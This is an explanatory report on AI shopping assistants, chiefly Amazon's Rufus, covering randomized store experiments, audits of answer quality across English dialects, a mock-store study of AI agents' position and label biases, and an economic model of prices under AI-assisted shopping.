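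Lost clicks would also have different consequences on Amazon. A website that loses a click from Google may lose the visitor altogether, but a shopper who reads an overview on Amazon is still in the store. A click lost by one seller may therefore go to another, and total clicks on Amazon could stay the same.

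## What randomized experiments in online stores found

An online store can avoid the self-selection problem by randomly choosing which shoppers get an AI feature. With enough shoppers, both groups will have about the same share of keen buyers, so if the group with the feature buys more, the feature is the likely reason. In the most relevant experiments, AI features raised sales by between zero and about 16%, and much of the difference depended on what shoppers had without AI.

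These tests are less informative about sellers. A test usually reaches a small share of a store's customers for a few days or weeks, so sellers have little reason to respond. If every customer had the feature, sellers might rewrite their product pages or bid differently on ads. They might also change their prices, because a product's price can affect both whether an assistant recommends it and how many people then buy it (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*).

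### Seven experiments on one platform

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It reports seven experiments that a large, unnamed online shopping platform ran from September 2023 to June 2024. The platform connects hundreds of thousands of mostly small sellers with buyers in more than 100 countries. In each experiment, one group got a process that used generative AI and the other got the platform's usual version.

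| Use of AI | What the control group got | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message saying that no help was available | 44,614 shoppers | Sales up 16.3% |
| Rewriting search queries | Basic translation of the query | 1,849,382 shoppers | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, if any | 4,772,937 shoppers | Sales up 2.1% |
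| Push messages to phones | Messages written by staff | 13,715,528 shoppers | No clear change in sales (up 1.6%) |
| Titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | 1,244,016 products | No clear change in sales (down 4.5%) |
| Contesting chargebacks (payments that buyers ask to have reversed) | Sellers, then outsourced staff | About 30,000 shoppers | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating customer service chats | English-speaking agents without translation | About 200,000 shoppers | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

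The last two results come from the platform's own analysts, who didn't report whether chance could explain them. The platform's managers chose which uses of AI to test, partly for their expected business value, so these uses are not typical. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two consulted for it.

The researchers also reported a failure, in which Google showed the ads with AI-written titles 7.7% less often than the others and clicks fell by 10.3%. They think the model, which had not been trained for advertising, dropped words that attract searches and clicks. The result may be relevant to the lamp seller whose sponsored prompts Amazon writes, although Amazon's software may be better suited to the job.

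### The chatbot

The chatbot experiment ran in September and October 2023. It included only shoppers who had asked for help before buying something that the platform itself sold. About two-thirds got a chatbot that could answer at any hour and in any language, and the rest got an automated message saying that customer service was unavailable.

Shoppers in the control group spent an average of about $1.69, counting the many who bought nothing. The chatbot raised that by 27 cents, or 16.3%. The standard error Fang and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 28%, so the chatbot probably did increase spending, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

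That comparison mixes the effect of AI with the effect of getting any answer. The platform also had human agents answer some shoppers, and sales were only 3.7% higher with the chatbot than with the agents, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures imply that human agents raised sales by about 12% over the automated message. Roughly three-quarters of the chatbot's gain might then have come from shoppers getting a competent answer, whether from AI or a person.

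The best results came from a chatbot that passed unresolved questions to a person. Sales were 25% higher than with no help and 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, though the evidence for the second figure is weaker.

Before May 2026, Amazon's shoppers could already find answers in reviews, in other customers' replies to questions and through the Rufus icon. The 16.3% figure is therefore a poor forecast of what happened when Amazon put AI answers in the search bar.

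### Rewriting searches

The search experiment is closer to Amazon's change in one respect, because it applied to people who were simply searching. It covered shoppers using Arabic, Japanese and Polish, for nine days each, in May and June 2024. The platform normally translated their queries into English before searching for products. For the treatment group, a language model inferred what the shopper meant and then wrote a clearer English query. Amazon's 2024 system similarly turned customers' questions into keywords.

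Shoppers who got the rewritten queries spent 2.9% more and clicked on 1.1% more products. There was weaker evidence that buyers looked at slightly fewer products before they bought. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in spending runs from just above zero to nearly 6%, even with 1.8 million people in the test. Most shoppers buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a lot, which makes small changes in sales hard to measure.

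The platform chose these three languages because its translation had worked poorly for them. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing poor translations, which Amazon has little need to do for Americans searching in English.

The experiment with product descriptions found a similar pattern. In the English-language test, adding AI-written text raised sales by 6.5% for products with descriptions under 50 words, but hardly changed sales for products with longer descriptions. An AI overview may likewise add little to an Amazon page that already has a detailed description and 2,000 reviews.

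### Conversion, order size and returns

The sales increases in these experiments came mainly from more people buying something. The chatbot raised the conversion rate from about 6.0% to 7.3%, an increase of 21.7%. Query rewriting raised conversion by 1.2% and product descriptions by 1.3%. Push messages raised it by 3.0%, although their effect on total sales was unclear.

Average spending per buyer, which the researchers call cart value, did not clearly change in any of the experiments. The confidence intervals make an increase above about 3% unlikely for the chatbot and above about 4% unlikely for query rewriting. Amazon says people who use its assistant spend 50% more per order. If Amazon's assistant affects shoppers similarly, most of that gap must come from who uses it and what they are shopping for.

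Query rewriting could have lowered the average by adding small purchases, but it added so few buyers that this is unlikely to have hidden a large increase.

A persuasive assistant might lead people to buy things they later regret, so Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year after purchase. Returns fell by 3.9% with AI-written descriptions and by 11.4% with AI-written push messages. Returns did not clearly change with the chatbot or the rewritten searches. The share of positive ratings rose by 4.5% with the chatbot, but only 1,008 shoppers in that comparison left ratings, and the evidence for the increase is weak.

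This is mildly reassuring, but the chatbot result doesn't rule out a rise in returns of about 13%. Unhappy customers may also keep a cheap product if returning it is too much trouble. The study doesn't show whether people trusted the store less or missed a better product.

### Which shoppers and sellers gained

The gains came mostly from shoppers who had recently spent little on the platform. Rewritten queries raised sales by 7.5% among shoppers whose spending in the previous 30 days was below the median, and had no clear effect on the others. The chatbot raised sales by 27.8% among the lower-spending shoppers and 6.8% among the others, though the difference between those groups is less certain.

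One likely explanation is that experienced shoppers already know how to find things. Amazon has many regular customers who, as Mehta said, know what to type. They may gain less from an assistant than newcomers do, unless it encourages them to ask for things they wouldn't have searched for by keyword.

Third-party sellers would like to know whether AI helps small businesses or favors large ones. The chatbot and product description experiments can't answer this because they covered only products that the platform sold itself. The search experiment gives some encouraging but imprecise results:

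| How the researchers divided sellers | Smaller or newer sellers | Larger or older sellers | Chance of a gap this large if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | Up 3.7% | Up 2.2% | 57% |
| Years on the platform | Up 5.4% | Up 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Number of sub-accounts, a rough sign of staff size | Up 5.2% | Up 0.2% | 5.2% |

The last two gaps just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The push message and Google ad experiments mostly found no clear difference between types of seller.

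The evidence was firmer for less popular products. Query rewriting raised their sales by 4.9% and had no clear effect on bestsellers. This suggests that interpreting searches better can help an obscure coffee grinder reach the people who want it. But shoppers in that experiment still got a full page of results. An AI answer that names only a few grinders might help popular ones instead, even if it uses the same rewritten query.

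### Suggested searches and shorter lists

Stores can also help shoppers by suggesting more specific searches instead of writing an answer. On one of China's largest shopping platforms, a customer who searched for "headphones" saw suggestions such as "bluetooth headphones", with pictures. Over 24 weeks, the suggestions raised spending by 3.2% and orders by 1.6%, according to *Platform Information Provision and Consumer Search* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Shoppers also learned to make more specific searches.

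Fang, Chen and colleagues explain that the suggestions came from human editors and from software that used patterns in other shoppers' behavior. The gain was about as large as the one from rewriting queries with a language model. The two platforms had different weaknesses to fix, so the similar gains don't show that the methods work equally well. But they do mean that a fair test of Amazon's AI answers should compare them with simpler search aids as well as with a plain results page.

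Suggested searches can also lead shoppers to consider more products. Zheng, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied them for 30 days with more than 58,000 customers of a food delivery platform. Sales rose by 1% to 2%, and purchases spread across a wider range of products and sellers. The system used BERT, an older language model, to compare the meanings of searches, and then ranked possible suggestions using information about the customer.

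*Priming in Search* reports that showing a list of popular searches at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, led people to make broader searches, view more products and buy more. Suggestions for headphones had instead made searches more specific, but purchases also rose. Putting a keyword in the search bar before the shopper types can also increase purchases and spending, according to INFORMS's *Prepopulated Search Bars Can Significantly Boost Online Sales, According to Research* (2025).

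Long, Sun and colleagues tested how many products a store should recommend, which bears on the claim that Rufus cut 50 choices to five. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba sent follow-up messages with different numbers of similar products to people who had shown interest in a product but not bought it.

*The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* (2025) found that, among 1.6 million people, the chance of buying something from the recommended set rose and then fell as the set grew. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall partly to larger sets discouraging some people from starting to look.

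A shorter list can therefore increase a store's sales, but the experiment doesn't show that five is the right number for Amazon, because people who get a message about a product they left behind may respond differently from people starting a search. A rise in total purchases also doesn't help a seller whose grinder was sixth and got left off the list.

### Newer models and stronger search engines

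The AI in the seven-part study dates from 2023 and 2024. Current models are much better at following complicated requests, so Amazon's assistant could plausibly do more for a shopper with an unusual need. Better models can't do much for someone who wants a simple product and searches for it by name, such as "bananas".

A newer experiment, *Generative Search* by Zheng, Zhu, Ye and Shen, appeared in *Management Science* in 2026. In a one-sentence summary, Guo and colleagues report that it found AI-enhanced search can increase purchases by turning people's underlying needs into effective queries, but they don't give the size of the increase or the model used. Published store experiments that clearly use late-2026 models are hard to find. Most of the experiments described here come from Chinese companies, and Amazon has not published a randomized test of Rufus or Alexa for Shopping.

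Some tests of other search improvements show that gains can be small when a store's search engine already works well. *Hi-Gen* (2024) describes a system in which a language model generates some of the products for a store's results page. In a one-week test on 4% of users, it raised the value of sales by 1.42%. In August 2026, Alibaba researchers reported that a new way of ranking products had raised sales value by 0.36% over 41 days, according to PPC Land. That increase is a lot of money for a company of Alibaba's size, though too small for shoppers to notice.

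### How far the results apply to Amazon

Amazon claims that Rufus users were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The experiments found much smaller increases in conversion, ranging from 1.2% for rewritten searches to 21.7% for a chatbot that replaced an automated refusal, even though everyone in the chatbot experiment had already wanted to ask a question. Compared with human agents, the chatbot had no detectable effect on conversion.

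Several of the experimental results are similar in size to Amazon's estimate of incremental sales, which is about 1.7% of its net sales. They make the estimate more plausible and give another reason to think that self-selection explains most of the 60% gap, but they don't confirm the estimate because the experiments tested different features in different stores.

Amazon's English-language search engine is hard for AI to beat on ordinary product searches. Amazon's own engineers found that it used to do much worse with full questions, so AI could make a large difference to those. If questions accounted for 5% of Amazon's sales from search, and AI raised sales from them by 16%, total sales from search would rise by only 0.8%. The effect would grow if the new search bar led people to ask more questions.

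The experiments also didn't test the most distinctive part of Amazon's change, which is showing a visible AI answer to someone who expected a list of products. Shoppers got the chatbot only if they asked for help. Query rewriting was on by default for everyone in its treatment group, but it only changed the list of products they saw. Some people may find a visible AI answer useful, while others may scroll past it or leave.

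These studies also don't report testing answers that contain sponsored products. Amazon might prefer an answer that sells slightly fewer lamps if it earns enough from ad clicks, but a measure of total sales alone would not include that ad revenue.

Amazon could test both effects by varying the answers and the ads separately. Outsiders could run a more limited test. In an experiment described in ProMarket, researchers used a browser extension to randomly vary whether people saw Google's AI summaries. A similar extension could hide AI answers on Amazon's website from half of a group of volunteers and record which products everyone opened. It wouldn't work in the Shopping app, which Amazon says has the fullest version of the new search bar.

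## Controlled tests of what AI shopping assistants say and choose

Outsiders can test Amazon's assistant by giving it a task and recording its response, but they can't switch its AI answers on and off for customers. Most published tests of this kind cover Rufus, which people generally liked using even though it made some elementary mistakes. The best evidence on why an AI model picks one product over another comes from a mock store where other companies' models chose the products.

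### Forty people shopping with Rufus

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 40 people in the United States two shopping tasks each, with a budget for each task. One group looked for a monitor and an outfit for a summer wedding with a green theme. The other looked for an office chair and a waterproof hiking jacket. A browser extension recorded what people typed and clicked, and they answered pop-up questions about their reasons.

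Everyone found something to put in the cart, typically in about six minutes, and rated their satisfaction with the item at 4.5 out of 5 on average. Conversations with Rufus were short, averaging 1.9 messages per session, and people clicked on an average of 1.2 of the products it recommended.

The high ratings are hard to interpret because nobody had to spend their own money, 10 of the 50 people recruited didn't finish, and no comparison group did the same tasks with ordinary search. The complaints are more informative. One participant said Rufus got their gender wrong and showed them men's clothing, and another said it mistook him for a woman. Others missed being able to see many products at once.

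About 23% of participants chose the same products as others who had the same task and assistant. This is mildly encouraging for sellers who fear that an assistant will send everybody to the same few products, but the sample was small, at about 20 people per task.

Sun and colleagues then built a "digital twin" of each participant, a simulated shopper that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a description of the person's background and habits. The twins did the same tasks with Rufus. They usually made the same decision as the participants about whether to buy, but chose the same product only 1.3% of the time.

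Two people would rarely choose the same product either. If four or five of the 20 people on a task chose the same product as someone else, two participants picked at random would match roughly 1% to 4% of the time. The twin therefore predicted its human's purchase about as well as a stranger's choice would have. The twins also clicked on more recommendations and rarely mentioned frustrations. Simulated shoppers may be a cheap way to find faults in an assistant, but they predict poorly which sellers will gain from it.

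Sun and colleagues also asked whether people liked Rufus better than ordinary search. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the humans or the twins preferred Rufus more strongly, so this comparison is of little use.

### Mistakes and uneven answers before May 2026

The earliest version of Rufus often didn't recommend any products. When a tester asked for the best winter cycling gloves, it gave links to product searches the tester could have typed, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Unhelpful AI Shopping Assistant*.

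By November 2024 Rufus was recommending products, but some of its recommendations were poor. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's AI shopping assistant Rufus is often wrong* reported tests by Juozas Kaziukėnas, founder of the online retail research company Marketplace Pulse. He found that Rufus didn't return the cheapest options when he asked for them. It included products that weren't TVs in its gaming TV recommendations, and it suggested marathon shoes that he said no runner or coach would choose.

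These examples come from one critic and don't give an error rate. Price is easy to check, but people can reasonably disagree about running shoes. Amazon has also changed the assistant's models since then, so the examples are more useful for deciding which mistakes to test for than for estimating how often they happen now.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested more systematically whether Rufus answers equally well when people write in different kinds of English. They started with questions that Amazon had suggested or said shoppers had asked, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. Software then rewrote each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, using grammar rules that linguists had documented.

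The researchers also made every version less formal in steps, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, then adding typos. This produced 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in Amazon's app from a new account, clearing the chat history each time. Repeating a prompt gave the same response, so they entered each one only once.

Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in the five dialects than to prompts in standard American English, and typos made the problem worse. On one jacket's product page, for example, Rufus answered "is this jacket machine washable?" with the correct care instructions but answered "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets.

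Rufus seems to have misclassified the query. Without "is", the sentence resembles a keyword search for a machine-washable jacket, and it responded as though the person wanted one. If query routing in the main search bar has the same weakness, some shoppers would get a list of products where others get an answer, and they would have no way of knowing. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Rules applied by software only approximate how people write. Native speakers had checked the software's output for every dialect except Singaporean English, but a real shopper might use fewer or different dialect features in a message to a store. The test also used an account with no history. Amazon's assistant might interpret a regular customer's question better because it could see their past purchases.

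None of these tests measured whether Rufus favored Amazon's own brands.

### What the assistant recommended after the launch

Autopilotbrand.com, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, ran the largest test of the new assistant. It compared 1,963 searches that named no brand, such as "queen mattress", with questions such as "what is the best queen mattress?" According to MerchantSpring's *The Third Shelf*, the company did this by hand from a US account in June 2026, because Amazon detects automated collection and blocks it or distorts the results.

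Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reports where the assistant's 12,810 recommendations stood in the ordinary results:

| Place in the ordinary search results | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Among the top ten organic listings | 36.1% |
| Elsewhere on the visible results page | 23.0% |
| Not on the visible page | 40.9% |

Marketplace Pulse's figures support a weaker claim than its conclusion that the assistant largely ignores search rank. Amazon sells so many mattresses that an assistant ignoring rank and everything related to it would hardly ever pick one of the top ten.

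The assistant made about 6.5 recommendations per question, of which about 2.4 were in the organic top ten. In a webinar transcript published by MerchantSpring, the company said the results pages contained 110,000 products in total, or about 56 per search. On those numbers, a top-ten product had roughly a 24% chance of appearing in the answer, compared with about 3% for any other product on the page. High-ranking products also tend to have more sales and better reviews, so their rank may not be the cause of the difference.

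The assistant may draw on Amazon's ordinary search engine even though it picked products that were missing from the results page. Amazon's 2024 system rewrote questions as keywords before it searched. If the assistant turned the mattress question into "queen mattress medium firm cooling", its picks could all have ranked near the top of a search that the testers never saw.

Mars United, a marketing agency, had similarly found that 36% of the products Rufus recommended were not on the first page of results, so recommending products from outside the first page doesn't seem to be new.

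Of the recommended products, 14.3% had a sponsored listing on the matching results page, and 83% of those also ranked organically, so about 2.4% of recommendations were visible on the page only because of an ad. Buying an ad in search doesn't appear to get a product into the assistant's answer. The evidence would be stronger if it included the share of all products on those pages that had ads, because 14.3% is low only if that share is higher. These figures cover ads in the search results, not the ads Amazon places inside conversations.

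These results all come from one account, so another customer's history might have led to different mattress recommendations. The company that collected the data also sells a service that is more attractive if search rank and ads no longer guarantee visibility. It presumably knows which recommendations were for Amazon's own brands. Comparing those brands' share of the recommendations with their share of the search results would be a useful first check for favoritism, but Marketplace Pulse doesn't report that comparison.

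The test didn't measure whether the recommendations were good, and some of Amazon's own research suggests that quality is hard to guarantee. AMALYTIX, a company that publishes advice for Amazon sellers, describes a paper in which Amazon researchers built a test environment for difficult shopping questions. They found that giving the AI more information and more research tools sometimes made its recommendations less focused, less personal or less accurate.

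### A mock store with shuffled shelves

The Autopilot test can't separate the effect of a product's rank from the effect of its quality, because Amazon ranks products partly on how well they sell. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by building their own store and shuffling the products' positions.

Each page of their store showed eight products in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. For each category, the researchers generated 500 pages. They put the products in random positions, slightly changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and added "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X Remaining" labels at random. An AI model then looked at a picture of each page and bought one item for a shopper with no stated requirements.

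The October 2025 version of the study gives detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports effects in the same directions but does not give their sizes, so the numbers below are for the older models.

To separate the effects, the researchers used a conditional logit model, a standard way to analyze choices among several options. It gives each product a score, U, which goes up or down with its position, labels, price and so on. The chance that the AI chooses product j from the eight on the page is then:

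e^U(j) / (e^U(1) + e^U(2) + … + e^U(8))

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, which multiplies e^U by about 3.4. If all eight products were identical apart from position, the published estimates would give these chances:

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
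| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, first | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, second | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, third | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5% | 4% | 12% |

A shopper unaffected by position would choose each product 12.5% of the time. All three models favored the top row overall, but the part of the row they chose most often varied by model.

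Suppose a seller's lamp is in the bottom right corner, where Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it 4.5% of the time. The seller buys an ad that moves the lamp to second place in the top row. The move alone raises its chance of being chosen to 27%, and the "Sponsored" label lowers that to about 24%, so the ad is still worth having. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the ad would reduce the lamp's sales, because the same move cuts its chance from 12% to 8% and the label lowers it further, to about 6%.

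The labels and other details also mattered when position stayed the same. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, single changes would have these effects:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
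| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |

The last two rows are calculated from the study's estimates. The penalty for the "Sponsored" label is small, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it is barely statistically significant. The "Overall Pick" label has a far larger effect. Amazon decides which products get such endorsements, so an assistant that responded this strongly to them would give Amazon a lot of influence over sales.

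An extra 0.1 stars influenced the models' choices more than a 10% discount, which is odd because many shoppers would barely notice the difference between 4.4 and 4.5. But in a separate test where a 0.1-star gap was the only difference between products, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product in 28.7% of trials. When products differed only by a small price gap, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time.

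### Which model does the shopping

The models also differed in which products they chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. No model picked the Amazon Basics stapler. This shows that a product can go completely unselected when AI models make the choice, but it isn't evidence of how Amazon's assistant treats Amazon's own brands.

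When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from choosing products in the bottom row more often to choosing those in the top row more often. A seller could lose sales after an update like this without changing anything, and the same could happen on Amazon whenever it changes its assistant's models.

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Position also mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the picture with a plain list of product data. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 then favored the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third. This version is closer to how Amazon's assistant works, because the assistant apparently gets product data from the search engine instead of looking at a screen.

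Human shoppers favor the top of a page too, and studies disagree about whether AI models are more or less sensitive to position. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with records of human shoppers. The models inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank deterred them less. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle of a list, a pattern the researchers didn't find in people.

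In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran more than 80,000 experiments with 17 models and found the opposite for final choices. Order, price, ratings and psychological nudges affected the models' decisions far more than people's, according to the MIT Media Lab, where the work was done. The two results may be compatible, since a model can read nearly every listing and still give too much weight to a small advantage when it decides.

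The MIT Media Lab also found that models treated a user's preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as fixed rules. A shopper with a $700 limit might happily pay $720 for a much quieter dishwasher, but an assistant that applied the limit strictly would never show it.

### What a new description can do

Allouah and colleagues also tested how much a seller could gain by rewriting a product's description. They had each model shop 200 times from the same eight products in shuffled positions. Then they picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. A second AI model was given the page, the product's features and every competitor's share of sales, and told to rewrite the description to appeal to the AI buyer without inventing features. The buyer then repeated the 200 trials.

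Rewriting a product's description raised its share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the gain came from a few large increases. The share did not clearly change in three-quarters of the 24 combinations of model and category, but a new description raised an office lamp's share by 16.3 points with GPT-4.1 and an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

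A seller is unlikely to see a gain as large as the lamp's. The researchers highlight the biggest increases among many attempts, and some of those were probably partly due to luck. The AI that wrote the descriptions also had data on how well every competitor was selling, which a seller on Amazon generally wouldn't have.

Also, only one seller changed its description in each test. The eight products' shares must add up to 100%, so every percentage point one product gained came from the others. If all eight sellers rewrote their descriptions, the average gain would be zero. Shoppers might benefit if the new text made real differences between the products clearer, but the experiment measured only what the AI bought.

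### How outsiders could audit Amazon's answers

The mock store's numbers don't apply directly to Amazon's search bar. Its models were given eight products and no information about the shopper, and they completed the purchase on their own. Amazon's assistant can use internal product data and the customer's history, and it usually suggests several products for the customer to choose from. Shuffling the products before passing them to the model would spread any position effect evenly across sellers, but Amazon hasn't said whether it does this.

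An outside audit would have to test Amazon's own system. Auditors can control what they ask and which account they use, but they need sellers' help to change a product's price, description or advertising:

| Question | What to vary | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets an AI answer? | Wording, dialect, typos, app or website | Whether an answer, a product list or both appear |
| Does history change the products? | New accounts and accounts with different purchases | Every product named, in order, and the reasons given |
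| Do ads affect unpaid recommendations? | A seller's campaign, on or off on random days | Labels, organic rank and whether the product appears |
| Does the assistant favor Amazon's brands? | Product categories and stated needs | Brand, price, rating and delivery time of products shown and left out |
| Are the answers correct? | Questions with one right answer, such as the cheapest pack of batteries | The full text, checked against product pages and manufacturers' specifications |

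Auditors should save the ordinary search results from the same account at the same time, since prices and rankings change constantly. They should also repeat some questions word for word. Harvey and colleagues got the same response each time in 2025, but if the current assistant varies its answers, a product could appear or disappear by chance.

The work would be slow because it would take many questions, and people would have to type them, since Amazon blocks automated collection. Suppose a lamp appears in 20% of relevant answers, and the auditors want to know whether advertising it raises that to 25%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, they would need about 1,100 different questions with the campaign on and another 1,100 with it off. This test of one lamp would be slightly larger than Autopilot's whole test.

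Even then, the auditors would know only what the assistant recommends. To find out how much its recommendations affect what people buy, they could give volunteers money to spend, show them copies of real answers with the products in random order, and let them look elsewhere in the store before buying.

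## What economic models predict for prices, sellers and shoppers

Short experiments and outside audits mostly miss how sellers change their prices in response to AI. Economists can use models to predict the effects of those changes under simplified assumptions. In the November 2026 version of their model, Guo and colleagues find that some shoppers can be worse off even when an assistant ranks products correctly and prices fall.

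### Three products and a distracted shopper

The model has three products, each from a different seller. A has the highest quality, B the second highest and C the lowest. A platform hosts two of them and takes a fixed share of their sales revenue, but earns nothing on the third, which is sold elsewhere. The products cost nothing to make, so each seller tries to maximize its revenue.

| Symbol | Meaning |
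|---|---|
| q | A product's quality |
| p | Its price |
| θ (theta) | How much a shopper will pay for one unit of quality |
| δ (delta) | The weight she gives to whichever of price or quality stands out less |

A product's true value to a shopper is θq − p, which is what its quality is worth to her minus its price. But when she compares two products, she gives too much weight to whichever attribute, quality or price, differs more in proportion. In the model, the proportional difference in quality is the gap between the two qualities divided by their sum, and the difference in price is calculated the same way.

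A product seems to be worth δθq − p if price stands out and θq − δp if quality does. Guo and colleagues assume that δ is between 0.5 and 1, where 1 means no distortion. The idea comes from salience theory, which the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed to explain why adding a product to a shelf can change how people see the others.

Without AI, the shopper compares only the two hosted products. An AI assistant uses her θ to choose the two products with the highest true value from all three and shows her those, but she still compares them in the same distorted way. An AI agent picks the product with the highest true value, and she approves the purchase unless that value is negative. Sellers know which of these arrangements applies when they set their prices, and each charges all shoppers the same price.

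### How a shopper loses when her product gets cheaper

Suppose a shopper has a θ of 1 and a δ of 0.7, so the attribute that stands out less counts at 70%:

| Products compared | Quality | Price | True value | What it seems worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI: A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 − 4.2 = 5.8 |
| Without AI: C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 − 2.1 = 1.9 |
| With the assistant: A | 10 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 7 − 5.8 = 1.2 |
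| With the assistant: B | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 − 3.5 = 1.4 |

When the shopper compares A with C, A's quality stands out because the quality gap is 43% of the total and the price gap is 33%. She buys A and gets a true value of 4. When she compares A with B, price stands out because the quality gap is 18% and the price gap is 25%. She buys B and gets a true value of 3.5, although A is still available and costs less than before.

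Guo and colleagues call this the "alignment paradox". The assistant is aligned with her interests in that it ranks the products correctly, but it doesn't account for how the second product will affect her choice. Showing A beside C, the worst of the three, would have served her better because she would then have bought A.

These prices are illustrative, not the model's equilibrium prices, at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. In equilibrium, price stands out with or without the assistant. The example still works that way if C costs 2 instead of 3, because A then beats C by 1.0 to 0.8.

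The paradox affects few shoppers in the cases the researchers checked. In one case, where A and C were hosted, about 0.8% of shoppers lost by switching from A to B. Consumer surplus, the total true value shoppers get, went up.

### What happens to prices

The table below applies the model's formulas to another of those cases. The qualities are 20, 16 and 10, δ is 0.5, and shoppers' θ values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One unit of money is $100. The last two rows average over all shoppers, including those who buy nothing.

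| | No AI, A and C hosted | No AI, A and B hosted | Assistant, A and B hosted | Agent, A and B hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A | $286 | $125 | $119 | $238 |
| Price of B | Not shown | $50 | $38 | $76 |
| Price of C | $71 | Not shown | $12 | $24 |
| Sales of hosted products | $184 | $94 | $83 | $166 |
| True value to shoppers | $714 | $875 | $881 | $797 |

If the platform had hosted A and C, the assistant would bring in B, which competes much more closely with each of them than they do with each other, and the prices of A and C would fall sharply. Whenever the platform hosts this pair and the model has an assistant equilibrium, the assistant lowers both prices, reduces the platform's profit and raises consumer surplus.

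If the platform already hosted A and B, the assistant brings in C. B cuts its price to compete with C, and A then has to respond to B's lower price. Shoppers gain slightly overall, but some lose. A shopper with a θ of 0.39 switches from A to B because B's price has fallen further than A's. She spends $87 less but gives up quality worth $156 to her. About 3% of shoppers lose by switching from A to B, and another 2.4% lose by switching from B to C.

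Shoppers buy the same products with the agent as with the assistant, but every price is twice as high. With the assistant, shoppers who focus on price undervalue quality by half, so sellers have to keep prices low. The agent counts quality in full, so sellers can charge more for it.

This comparison depends heavily on δ. If shoppers weighed price and quality correctly, the assistant and the agent would lead to the same prices. With a δ of 0.7, the agent's prices in this kind of equilibrium would be about 43% higher than the assistant's, rather than double.

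### Why a seller may not cut its price to use its visibility

B appears in every shortlist, beside C for shoppers who care less about quality and beside A for the rest. Because B charges everyone the same price, a discount meant to win C's customers also goes to people who would have paid more. This weakens B's incentive to cut its price, even though a cut could win customers from both groups.

In a case with qualities of 12, 3.2 and 2 and a δ of 0.5, B charges $36 and C charges $11. B would have to cut its price to about $24 before it won any of the shoppers who see it beside C. If its rivals kept their prices the same, B's best price for winning some of those shoppers would be about $19, and its revenue would be 18% lower than at $36. B therefore leaves those shoppers to C, even though the assistant keeps showing them B.

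That retreat also helps A, which now faces a less aggressive rival. With the same two products hosted, adding AI raises A's price from $236 to $238 and B's from $31 to $36. B sells about 14% fewer units but earns almost the same revenue. An Amazon seller that counted only its appearances in AI answers would miss this trade-off between price and units sold, because a product can appear constantly to shoppers the seller has no good reason to win.

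The platform and shoppers both gain in this case too. Sales of the hosted products rise by 2%, but consumer surplus rises by less than 0.1%. Some shoppers gain by moving up from B to A, and others by buying C instead of nothing. Their gains barely outweigh the losses of shoppers who pay more for A or B, or who move down from B to C.

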